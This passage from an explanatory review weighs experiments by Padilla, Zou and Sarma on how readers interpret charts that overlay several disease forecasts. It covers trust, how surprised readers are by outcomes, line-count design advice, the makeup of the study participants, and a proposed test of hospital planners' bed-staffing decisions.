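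This second recommendation is questionable. In Zou and colleagues' data, the gain in trust is small, and readers of these charts more often drew ranges that missed the outcome and were more surprised by it. An agency that publishes every week may lose trust over time because of those surprises. Zou and colleagues suggest that less surprise could help to build long-term trust, but their participants saw all five dates in a single session of about 20 minutes. Testing this would require following the same readers over several weeks of real forecasts.

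The experiments give more consistent support to a few practical choices:

- Six to nine lines are usually enough, and fewer may do if the lines overlap.
- The designer should choose the lines by a fixed rule and explain what each one stands for, since readers tend to count lines as votes.
- Faint lines need care, because readers may treat them as unlikely.
- A single extreme forecast on top of an interval confuses people, so it needs an explanation or a place among other models' lines.

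None of these experiments tested CDC's current display, which combines a band with a separate line for every model. The lines might correct the impression that the forecasts cluster in the middle, but those outside the band might confuse readers, as the extra lines did in 2021.

### Who took part?

Padilla's, Zou's and Sarma's teams all recruited U.S. residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants in Padilla's first two experiments on trust were 25 to 26 years old on average, and around 80% of Zou's had taken university-level courses. People who distrust health agencies or rarely look at charts may react differently.

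No experiment of this kind appears to have measured how accurately health officials read these charts. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* began with interviews of three climate experts, who regularly compare several forecasts. Two thought readers were especially likely to misunderstand a chart that reduces the forecasts to one summary.

Officials might interpret disagreeing forecasts better than volunteers, because they see the forecasts every week and can learn which models tend to be wrong. However, Padilla and colleagues cite research showing that people misread intervals regardless of expertise, and even after training.

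Researchers could fairly easily use the Hub's archive to test how officials read forecasts. They could show hospital planners the forecasts as they stood on randomly chosen past dates, so that good and bad forecasts would appear about as often as they really did. The planners would decide how many beds to staff, and researchers would compare those numbers with the beds needed for the recorded admissions. This would measure how many beds would sit empty, or how many patients would go without one, when planners misread a chart. Trust ratings and estimates clicked on a screen can't measure that.
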